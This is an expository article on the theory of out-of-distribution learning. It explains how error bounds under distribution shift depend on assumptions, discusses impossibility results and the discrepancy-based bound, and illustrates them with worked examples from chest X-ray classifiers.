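# Broad assumptions and tight error bounds in the theory of out-of-distribution learning

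## What an error bound under distribution shift says

Out-of-distribution learning is the study of machine learning models used on data that differ from their training data. Its theory consists largely of error bounds, which are theorems that give an upper limit on a model's error rate on the new data, under some assumption about how those data relate to the training data. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), Redko, Morvant and colleagues credit Ben-David and colleagues with the first rigorous treatment, in 2007, and list several dozen bounds published since.

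Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a standard example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained at the NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients.

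Recent models sometimes lose much less. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital dropped by only 0.9 to 2.7 AUC points on two other American collections. But large drops still occur. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, reports that a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate within that group and 79.5% accurate on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. In all three studies, the researchers measured the drop using labelled X-rays from the second place. A useful bound would give an upper limit on the drop before those labelled X-rays were obtained.

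### The bound when nothing changes

The theory describes each hospital by a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, here an X-ray, and y is its label, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The labelled training data come from the source distribution S, and people use the trained model on the target distribution T. A predictor h assigns a label to each input, and its risk on a distribution is its expected error there, written R_S(h) for the source and R_T(h) for the target. If each wrong label counts as 1 and each right label as 0, risk is the error rate. The Guangzhou model thus has an estimated source risk of 2.1% and an estimated target risk of 20.5%.

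A learner cannot observe even the source risk. It can only compute the empirical risk, the share of its m training examples that h gets wrong. Training then picks a predictor with low empirical risk from a hypothesis class H, the set of predictors the learner may choose from. The chosen predictor's empirical risk tends to be lower than its source risk, because training chose it for its fit to the sample, and a richer class is more likely to contain a predictor that fits the sample by chance. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers on d features, it is d + 1.

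Redko and colleagues state the ordinary bound as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every h in a class of VC dimension V satisfies

$$R_S(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(V \ln\frac{2em}{V} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

where the first term on the right is the empirical risk. In words, the true error rate is at most the training error rate plus a penalty, which grows with the richness of the class and shrinks as examples accumulate. Take a linear classifier on 100 measurements from each X-ray, so that V = 101, with 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. The penalty is 0.187. A classifier that errs on 3% of its training examples therefore has a guaranteed source risk of at most 21.7%. With V = 10,000 and the same data the penalty is 1.26, which exceeds the largest possible error rate. A bound at or above that maximum is vacuous,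 and large neural networks have VC dimensions well beyond 10,000.

This is a uniform convergence bound because it holds for every h in a class, and a finite class shows where the penalty comes from. For one predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that empirical and true risk differ by more than ε to 2exp(−2mε²). For N predictors, the probability that at least one has a gap that large is at most 2N exp(−2mε²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/2m). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) presents this version. With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.03. For an infinite class, the VC dimension plays the role of ln N. The method's weakness is that the penalty accounts for every predictor in the class, including those that no training run would ever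 return.

In PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the learner fixes a probability distribution over predictors, called the prior, before seeing the data and ends training with another, called the posterior. The bound limits the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from the posterior. Its penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In a common version the penalty is √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)). A divergence of 5,000 with 100,000 examples gives a penalty of about 0.16 however many parameters the model has, so PAC-Bayes is attractive for neural networks. However, the guarantee covers a randomised predictor, and the corresponding bound for a majority vote over the posterior is twice as large.

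### The term that shift adds

Both kinds of bound concern the source risk. The quantity of interest is the target risk, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as a sum:

$$R_T(h) = R_S(h) + \big[R_T(h) - R_S(h)\big]$$

This holds by arithmetic, without any assumptions. For the Guangzhou model, it is 20.5 = 2.1 + 18.4, in percentage points. The whole difficulty is the bracketed term, which the ordinary bound does not constrain. Kouw and Loog attribute this to Hoeffding's inequality, which describes how an average over a sample deviates from its own expected value. As more source examples are collected, their average error tends toward the source risk. A million more X-rays from Guangzhou would therefore shrink the sampling penalty but leave the 18.4 points as unknown as before.

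Labelled source data alone cannot determine the bracket, because it depends on both the source and target distributions. For example, the Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 at the NIH and by 0.046 at Indiana University's hospital network, the third system that Zech and colleagues studied. The Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the smaller fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the training data and the network were the same in both comparisons, so no calculation on the Mount Sinai data alone could have distinguished between the two targets. When the target contains inputs that the source never produces, an impossibility theorem formalizes this difficulty.

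### Kinds of shift

To get any further, a theorem has to assume that something stays the same. The usual names for shifts record what that something is.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, P(y|x), stays fixed. Kouw and Loog give the example of a pollster who stands on a city's main square and asks whether the city is overpopulated. Most passers-by live in the crowded centre and tend to say yes. People at a given address would answer the same way at home, but the sample contains too many addresses in the centre.

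Under label shift, also called prior shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, a new maintenance policy may make machine faults rarer without changing the readings that a faulty machine gives.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Suppose a model predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and after training, the people who assign the labels start counting more conditions as complications. A patient with the same measurements can now have a different correct label. Because this can happen without any change in the inputs, Kouw and Loog hold that adapting to concept shift requires labelled target data.

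Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups within the data while the task in each group stays the same. Of the 31,076 portable X-rays at Mount Sinai with a recorded department, 93% came from inpatient wards and 7% from the emergency department. A hypothetical classifier that errs on 5% of ward images and 30% of emergency images would have a risk just under 7% on this mixture. In a clinic that handles only emergencies, its risk would be 30%, even though the images and labels mean the same thing there.

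A shift satisfies overlap if every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The patients in CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, were between 18 and 90 years old, while those in the Vietnamese collection Pedi-CXR were under ten. If a model takes age as an input, there is no overlap at all between CheXpert as the source and Pedi-CXR as the target. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the source data define no labelling rule for inputs the source never produces. The usual measure of concept shift, an average difference between the source rule and the target rule, can therefore take any value on those inputs. Without overlap, one cannot say how much of a shift is covariate shift and how much is concept shift.

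Real shifts seldom fit just one of the named types. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old and the NIH's 47, which changes the inputs. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images, which changes the label frequencies. Human curators labelled the Indiana images, a rule-based text program labelled the NIH images, and a text model trained on a few hundred hand-labelled reports labelled the Mount Sinai images. The same X-ray might therefore have received different labels in different places, which adds some concept shift. Zhao treats the names as "diagnostic language, not guarantees". A theorem about covariate shift applies to a pair of hospitals only if P(y|x) is the same in both, so anyone applying it needs grounds for believing that.

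### What the learner may have to work with

What counts as grounds depends on the data. With labelled source data alone, every statement about the target rests on assumption.

Often the learner also has unlabelled target inputs. For example, a hospital can export its X-rays long before anyone annotates them. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation, and most of the bounds in this field apply to it. The learner can use unlabelled inputs to compare the two input distributions directly, but not to tell whether a difference is harmful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two public chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm in all six trials. Those alterations were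 artificial, but it is true in general that a detectable shift need not be harmful. Conversely, concept shift can ruin a classifier even when the input distribution stays the same.

A small random sample of labelled target data is enough to bound the target risk directly. Suppose we draw 200 target X-rays at random, have them labelled and count the model's errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate is within about 10 percentage points of the target risk with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labels, it is within about 4. This requires no assumption about the shift. Bounds that rely on source labels and assumptions should therefore be judged against what an afternoon or two of annotation would give.

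Finally, in domain generalisation, the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the target is an environment the learner has not seen. Data from several environments can expose patterns that hold in one place and fail in another, but pooling the data does not ensure that training avoids such patterns. When Zech and colleagues trained one network on Mount Sinai and NIH data together, it scored 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone, without using the images, already gave 0.861, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A separate network could tell which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The pooled network could therefore improve its score a great deal by recognising the hospital, which did not help in Indiana. Pooling did not lower the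 score in Indiana, where the single-hospital networks scored 0.725 and 0.756, but it made the score on familiar hospitals a poor guide to the score elsewhere.

### Valid, tight and estimable

A bound on target risk should be valid, tight and estimable. A bound is valid if it holds with the stated probability whenever its assumptions do. It is tight if it is close to the true target risk, and it should at least not be vacuous. It is estimable if the learner can compute it from the available data, which usually include no target labels.

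A bound can easily have any two of these properties. "The target risk is at most 1" is valid and needs no data, but it is too loose to be useful. "The target risk is at most the source risk plus the difference between the two" is valid and exactly tight, but evaluating it requires already knowing the target risk. "The target risk is at most the source risk plus two points" is easy to compute and would be useful if true, but it is false for the Guangzhou model.

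Published theorems mostly fall short on tightness and computability. Redko and colleagues' survey includes a table of bounds, with 16 of the 24 entries marked as containing a term that cannot be estimated. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, looked for bounds that are both tight and computable and found that those computed for image classifiers were vacuous. The mathematical validity of a bound is less often in doubt, but it always depends on assumptions, and the proof doesn't establish whether they hold in a given hospital.

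Those assumptions determine how tight the bound is, because each one rules out some target distributions. The distributions that remain, given what the learner has observed, form the uncertainty set, and a valid bound has to cover the worst of them. If we assume nothing, the set includes a hospital where the classifier gets every label wrong, so the only valid bound is 1. If we assume that the second hospital has the same distribution as the first, the ordinary bound applies unchanged, but none of the hospitals above were that similar. Kouw and Loog observe that an assumption often tightens a bound precisely because it excludes the settings where the assumption fails.

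## Why a wider assumption gives a weaker guarantee

A valid bound has to cover the worst distribution in the uncertainty set, and this is enough to make broad assumptions costly. Call the set U, and let B be the bound that the learner computes from its data for a classifier h. The data fit every member of U, so B is the same number whichever member is the real target. If B were lower than the risk on some member, it would be false whenever that member was the real one. A valid bound therefore satisfies

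$$B \;\ge\; W(U) = \sup_{T \in U} R_T(h)$$

where sup, short for supremum, is the highest risk in U, or the value that the risks approach if none is highest. Now weaken the assumption, so that U grows into a larger set U′. Every distribution in U is still in U′, so W(U′) is at least as high as W(U). The argument makes no use of the model, the training method or the technique of proof, so improving these cannot get around it.

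Published theorems allow the bound to fail with a small probability δ, but this changes little. If two targets produce the same data with the same probability, the same bound must still hold for both, except in those rare failures.

W(U′) may also equal W(U). Suppose an X-ray classifier ignores the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. The uncertainty set can then include hospitals with every possible stamp without changing the worst risk. Widening an assumption weakens the guarantee only if it adds a target on which the classifier does worse than on any target already in the set.

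### Unavoidable gap and proof slack

The distance between a bound and the true target risk has two parts:

$$B - R_T(h) = \big[W(U) - R_T(h)\big] + \big[B - W(U)\big]$$

The first bracket is the unavoidable gap. Only more data or a narrower assumption can reduce it. The second bracket is slack in the proof, which better mathematics can remove. One cannot tell from a loose bound alone which of the two makes it loose. To show that a gap is unavoidable, one has to find a target that satisfies the assumption, fits the data and has a high risk.

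We can compute both parts in a small example. A hypothetical source hospital trains a classifier on two kinds of X-ray, A from ward patients and B from emergency patients. The target hospital also has X-rays of children, C, which the source hospital never sees. Within A and within B, the mix of images is the same at both hospitals.

| Kind of input | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate |
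|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | unknown |

The source risk is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.038. Under covariate shift, the error rates on A and B carry over to the target. If the learner also knows the shares in the target, A and B contribute 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.09 to the target risk. C could contribute anything from 0 to 0.10, because there are no labelled images of children. The target risk therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.19, and the tightest valid upper bound is 0.19.

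Now suppose the learner knows the source risk but not which inputs the errors fall on. It also knows that the density ratio is at most 4 on inputs that occur in the source, and that 10% of the target consists of inputs that do not. The errors make up 3.8% of the source, and those inputs could be up to four times as common in the target, so they contribute at most 0.152 to the target risk. Adding the unseen 10%, all of which could be errors, gives a bound of 0.252. The extra 0.062 comes from not knowing where the errors are. In fact the errors on ward patients became rarer, but a learner that knows only the total error rate cannot use that.

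The total variation distance describes the shift even more crudely. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. Here it is half the sum of the differences in the table, (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.4. The inputs that the classifier gets wrong have probability 0.038 in the source, so they have probability at most 0.038 + 0.4 = 0.438 in the target. If the labels can change freely, the bound is 1, even if the learner knows the target's input distribution exactly.

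Suppose the classifier's true error rate on children is 30%, so that the true target risk is 0.12.

| What the learner assumes and knows | Worst target risk | Unavoidable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, error rates on A and B, target shares | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Covariate shift, source risk, density ratio at most 4, 10% unseen | 0.252 | 0.132 |
| Covariate shift, source risk, total variation distance 0.4 | 0.438 | 0.318 |
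| Labels may change freely | 1 | 0.88 |

Some target in each uncertainty set attains the worst risk, so none of these figures includes proof slack. If a theorem added the full sum of the differences, 0.8, instead of half of it, its bound would be 0.838, which is 0.718 above the true risk. A more careful proof would remove 0.4 of that gap, but the other 0.318 would remain in any proof from the same assumption.

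Assumptions cannot always be ordered from narrow to wide, however. A target with a density ratio of at most 4 could lie at a total variation distance of 0.775 from the source, and a target at a distance of 0.4 could contain 30% unseen inputs. Neither assumption's set of targets contains the other's, so which assumption gives the smaller bound depends on the classifier. At a source risk of 0.10, both bounds equal 0.5. At 0.15, the density ratio gives 0.7 and the total variation distance gives 0.55, the reverse of the order in the table. A learner who knows that both assumptions hold can use the smaller bound.

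### The red pixel and grue

The unseen children contribute up to 0.10 to the worst case because nothing relates their labels to the adults' labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example in which every target input has this problem. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. It then receives a photo in which that pixel is yellow.

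Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network should compute x, but it may have learned x ⊕ y, the "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules agree when y is 0 but give opposite answers when y is 1, so a network that learned x ⊕ y would then call all cats dogs and all dogs cats. Both rules fit the training photos perfectly, and Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent x ⊕ y almost as easily as x.

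The example was chosen because nobody expects a real classifier to fail like this, yet the ordinary theory cannot explain even this trivial success. Neither can bounds that add a distance between the source and target inputs, since the one pixel that differs between them makes that distance as large as it can be. Real classifiers do pick up irrelevant cues, as the pooled pneumonia network did when it used the hospital of origin, but that cue varied within the training data and helped to predict the label. A pixel that never varies in training has no effect on the training error, so the training error cannot show whether the network depends on it.

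Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to the "new riddle of induction", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was therefore both green and grue. The observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two imply different colors for every emerald after that date.

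Goodman answered the objection that grue is needlessly complicated by arguing that complexity depends on the vocabulary. Suppose "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic words would find green odd, because they could define it only as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". In machine learning, the way a hypothesis class encodes its predictors corresponds to the vocabulary. One could build a class in which x ⊕ y is easy to express and x is complicated, and a learner that favours simple expressions would then return x ⊕ y.

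Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class are fixed, whether generalisation succeeds still depends on which hypothesis the algorithm chooses from those that fit the sample. They propose preferring rules that use few input features, and they prove a guarantee for this approach. Any such preference adds an assumption about the world, which can improve the bound by excluding grue-like rules from the uncertainty set.

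### Impossibility theorems with unlabelled target data

In the cat and dog example, the learner had no information about the target. Unlabelled target inputs would at least have revealed the yellow pixels, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a learner with such inputs may still do no better than guessing.

Ben-David and colleagues considered three common assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that the source and target share the same labelling rule. The second is low discrepancy, where discrepancy is a distance between two input distributions that counts only differences a hypothesis class can detect. The third is low joint error, written λ, which is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single predictor in the class achieves. Earlier work had shown that low discrepancy and low joint error together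 are sufficient for learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either one. For any discrepancy above zero, there are source and target input distributions on which every learner can fail. However many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs the learner has, some shared labelling rule gives it a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The same holds with low joint error in place of low discrepancy.

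The construction for low discrepancy uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source distribution gives equal probability to the 1,000 odd points, all labeled 0, and the target distribution gives equal probability to the 1,000 even points. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right of it. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the interval between their cuts, so the discrepancy depends only on the probabilities the two distributions give to intervals. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so these probabilities differ by at most 0.001. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both distributions.

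One candidate rule for the target labels all even points 0, and another labels them all 1. The learner gets the same data under both rules, odd points labeled 0 and even points without labels. Any classifier it returns mislabels each even point under exactly one of the rules, so its two target risks add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Since this holds for every sample, there is at least one rule under which the risk is 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, and the learner fails on that rule.

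In the same construction, the missing assumption of a low λ would let the learner safely predict 0. If the even points all have the label 0, a threshold that predicts 0 everywhere is perfect on both distributions, so λ is 0. If they all have the label 1, every threshold that does well on one distribution does badly on the other, so λ is about 1. Assuming a low λ therefore removes the second rule from the uncertainty set. But the learner has no target labels, so it cannot check whether λ is low.

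To show that low joint error is not enough either, Ben-David and colleagues confine the alternating points to a short stretch at one end of the line, which contains the whole target distribution but only a small fraction of the source. Under either rule, some threshold then has low risk on both distributions, because errors on source points in the stretch add little to the source risk.

In these constructions the target inputs never occur in the source, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon persists if one gives each missing point a very small probability there. Overlap then holds formally, but a training sample of realistic size is unlikely to contain any of those points. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists seven hardness results for domain adaptation, five of which hold under covariate shift.

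A cleverer algorithm does not help. One popular method gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, and this method helps on one and hurts on the other. In both, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The threshold with the lowest source risk cuts at 0.7, so it predicts 0 for every target input. If the target labels are all 1, ordinary training gets every target input wrong, and reweighting corrects this because the source examples above 0.9 have label 1. Reweighting makes the same change when the target labels are all 0, but then the original predictions were all correct and the new ones are all wrong. Covariate shift would rule out this second case, but both cases satisfy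 it if the source and target points above 0.9 alternate.

Stronger assumptions can make learning possible but still leave the learner needing many examples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift, a very strong relationship between the source and target distributions, and a small class containing a predictor that makes no errors on the target. Even so, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. A rough count suggests why. Labels carry over directly only where an input appears in both samples. If a thousand source examples and a thousand target inputs are drawn uniformly from a million possibilities, we expect one match between the samples on average. With a billion possibilities, we expect 0.001. A 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels already has about 10³⁰ possible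 values.

Ben-David and Urner also prove nearly matching upper bounds in some settings. In these settings, most of the required examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect. The learner then needs only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning with the same VC dimension requires.

### The same limit without any shift

Unseen inputs also cause trouble when the source and target are identical, if the model is rich enough. Large neural networks are usually overparameterized, meaning roughly that they have many more parameters than training examples. Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested more than a dozen published bounds on such networks and found none that was tight in every case. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every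 learning algorithm and every distribution. They prove that no bound computed from the training set and the trained model alone can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting.

Their proof resembles the argument about odd and even points. Take a class of VC dimension d and a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. All d inputs are equally likely, and the true labelling is chosen at random from the 2^d possibilities. With at most d/2 training examples, at least half of the inputs remain unseen. Suppose training returns a predictor h that fits every example. If the algorithm always picks h when it fits, and h happens to match the true labelling, its risk is 0. If the algorithm instead picked h at random from all the predictors that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is about 1/4 or more. A formula that depends only on h and the training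 set gives the same number in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

The problem extends beyond one contrived distribution. Gastpar and colleagues show that every such formula fails about half of the time on at least one of the two kinds of case. In one example, they take a fixed collection of natural images, use half as many training examples as there are images, and assume nothing about how the images relate to their labels. No formula can then estimate the true error to within 1/8 more reliably than a random guess.

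A formula that also takes the algorithm into account can tell these two cases apart. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm performs well on certain labelling rules within a rich enough class, it performs badly on others, and the training data are often not enough to tell which kind of rule produced them. In one example with 11 possible labels, the true rule is linear in modular arithmetic. Any two such rules disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so a trained predictor is either perfect or wrong on about 91% of inputs. For algorithms with a built-in bias towards a linear subset of these rules, and with fewer examples than input coordinates, no formula can estimate the risk to within 0.45 with a probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

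Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may read these theorems differently. Their formal definition of an overparameterized setting may not fit every case of interest, and it is debatable which published bounds the theorems cover. One can also argue that uniform tightness matters little, because researchers can easily check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network. That argument is reasonable when held-out data come from the right distribution. Under shift, the check requires labelled target data, and anyone who has those can estimate the target risk without the bound. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which "nice" distributions a bound is meant for, or which properties of the algorithm it relies on. Naming the distributions narrows the uncertainty set, just as a stronger assumption about shift does.

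### Averaging over shifts instead of taking the worst

A bound that allows for the worst shift may be far too pessimistic about the typical one, because most shifts are not chosen to cause errors. Hospitals, for example, don't relabel their X-rays to make a classifier fail. The worst case is more relevant when someone does choose the shift, as spammers do when they rewrite messages to get past a filter.

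If the supremum goes, something has to replace it. The most direct replacement is an average. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume a probability distribution π over triples (p, q, f), where p is the source input distribution, q is the target input distribution and f is the labelling rule that they share. The learner knows π but not the triple that chance has produced. It sees labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and its score is its target risk averaged over π. The best learner follows from Bayes' rule. It works out how probable each labelling rule is given the data, and for each input it predicts the label with the highest total probability. Its expected risk on the target is

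$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\Big[\max_y \rho(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where ρ(y|x) is the probability, given the data, that x has the label y.

Averaging turns the range from 0.09 to 0.19 in the X-ray example into a single number. If the learner believes that the classifier errs on a child's X-ray with probability 0.2, the expected target risk is 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.11. With a probability of 0.5, it is 0.14. In the example with odd and even points, if the two rules are equally probable, every learner has an expected risk of 1/2, even without an adversary. If π gives the rule "all even points are 0" a probability of 0.99, a learner that predicts 0 has an expected risk of 0.01. In both examples, the expected risk depends on a probability that the source data provide no evidence about.

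An example from Dong and colleagues shows how much of the improvement comes from averaging. The inputs lie on a circle, and the labelling rule is a straight line through the centre, with all directions equally probable. The source covers one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the optimal risk is 0, because any line through the centre gives opposite points opposite labels. The risk is 0 in the worst case as well as on average, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption about lines. If the target is a neighbouring quarter and all source labels agree, the line may cross the target anywhere. The best guess is that it crosses in the middle, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.5 and an average risk of 0.25, so averaging halves the risk.

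In another example, the boundary between the labels always passes through the centre of the target inputs. The learner can then find the boundary from unlabelled data, and the optimal risk is 0 even though the source and target do not overlap. This result depends on the link between where the target inputs lie and how they are labelled. If π is wrong about that link, the learner cannot detect the mistake, because doing so would require target labels.

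A probability over shifts is a more detailed assumption than an uncertainty set. A set lists which targets are possible, while π also assigns each of them a probability, including those the data cannot tell apart. A learner that gives green emeralds a high prior probability and grue ones a low one will predict sensibly, but the preference comes from its prior, not from the emeralds. Dong and colleagues accept that in practice people often cannot specify π precisely, but they expect this to be easier where experts can describe how the source and target relate, for example with two graphical models that share a structure.

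A bound on the average is also weaker than a worst-case bound. The average target risk can be 5% even if the risk is 50% at one hospital in ten and zero at the rest. A bound on the average may be enough for a company that sells the classifier to hundreds of hospitals, but it does little to reassure patients at a hospital where the risk is 50%. A guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of hospitals would be more informative, though like the average it requires a probability distribution over hospitals. Another option is to keep the supremum but take it over a smaller set, as in a bound for neural networks that considers only the disagreements that further training can find.

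One might instead estimate the distribution over shifts from experience. Suppose a finished classifier has been tried at 20 hospitals drawn at random from a pool, and the next hospital is drawn the same way. The chance that the classifier's risk at the next hospital exceeds its risk at all 20 earlier ones is then at most 1 in 21. This guarantee does not need a supremum over shifts, but it depends on the number of hospitals, so a million more X-rays from the same 20 would not improve it. Learners that train on several environments likewise face lower bounds on how many environments they need. The guarantee also assumes that the next hospital is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, which would not be true of a children's hospital that buys the classifier after 20 general hospitals have tested it.

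Ben-David and colleagues suggest three requirements for a usable assumption. It should be expressible mathematically, it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee, and an expert in the field should be able to judge reliably whether it holds for the task. In 2010, it seemed to them that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three. A distribution over shifts easily meets the first two. The third is harder, because a radiologist can judge whether pneumonia looks the same in children as in adults, but can rarely assign a probability to every way it might differ.

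## Bounds from the discrepancy between source and target inputs

In the example with odd and even points, a low joint error λ ruled out the labelling on which the learner failed. That condition comes from the best-known bound in the field, under which the target risk is at most the sum of the source risk, a distance between the two input distributions, and λ. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives its standard form. The bound does not assume covariate shift, and it is still useful without that assumption if some predictor in the class does well on both distributions.

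### Deriving the bound

Ben-David and colleagues begin with a cruder result. The target risk is at most the source risk, plus the sum of the differences between the two input distributions, plus the average difference between the two labelling rules. This theorem gave a bound of 0.838 in the example with ward and emergency patients. Ben-David and colleagues object that the distance between input distributions cannot be estimated accurately from any finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and that it counts every difference, including differences on sets of inputs where no predictor in the class could make its errors.

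The H-divergence keeps only the differences that some predictor in the class H can pick out:

$$d_{H}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h \in H}\big|P_S(h(x)=1) - P_T(h(x)=1)\big|$$

One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier from H to distinguish source inputs, labeled 0, from target inputs, labeled 1. Suppose the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction a of the source inputs and a fraction b of the target inputs. If H contains the opposite of each of its predictors, half the divergence is 1 − (a + b). This value is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it separates the two distributions perfectly.

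For a bound on risk, what matters is where a predictor errs, and an error is a disagreement with the correct label. Ben-David and colleagues therefore look at the sets of inputs on which two predictors from H disagree. Write R_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and R_T(h, h′) for the same probability in the target. The HΔH-divergence measures how well such disagreements can tell the two input distributions apart:

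$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in H}\big|R_S(h,h') - R_T(h,h')\big|$$

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the predictor with the smallest sum of source and target risk, so that λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*). If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). Since h and h* are one of the pairs in the supremum, moving their disagreement from the target to the source costs at most half the divergence. Finally, when h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Adding these up gives

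$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The learner has only samples, so the full theorem uses the observed divergence and adds a penalty of 4√((2V ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) for m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For a linear classifier on 100 measurements, with 100,000 unlabelled X-rays from each hospital and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 0.63. A penalty of 0.31 would be enough, because the term comes from a lemma about the full divergence and the bound uses only half the divergence.

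### An example with every term computed

Suppose a program gives each X-ray an opacity score from 1 to 6, and a hospital predicts pneumonia when the score reaches some cut-off. The class H consists of these cut-offs. Both hospitals label the images by the same rule, but no cut-off fits that rule perfectly, because images with a score of 3 show pneumonia and images with a score of 4 do not.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
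|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Share of target | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The cut-off with the lowest source risk is 5. It misclassifies only images with a score of 3, so its source risk is 0.15 and its target risk is 0.20. It also has the lowest sum of the two risks in the class, 0.35, so λ = 0.35. A cut-off of 3 misclassifies only images with a score of 4 and has a sum of 0.40.

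Two cut-offs disagree on the scores between them. The frequency of disagreement differs most between source and target for the cut-offs 4 and 6, which disagree on scores 4 and 5. Those scores make up 0.50 of the source and 0.30 of the target, so half the divergence is 0.20. The bound is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.70, and the true target risk is 0.20.

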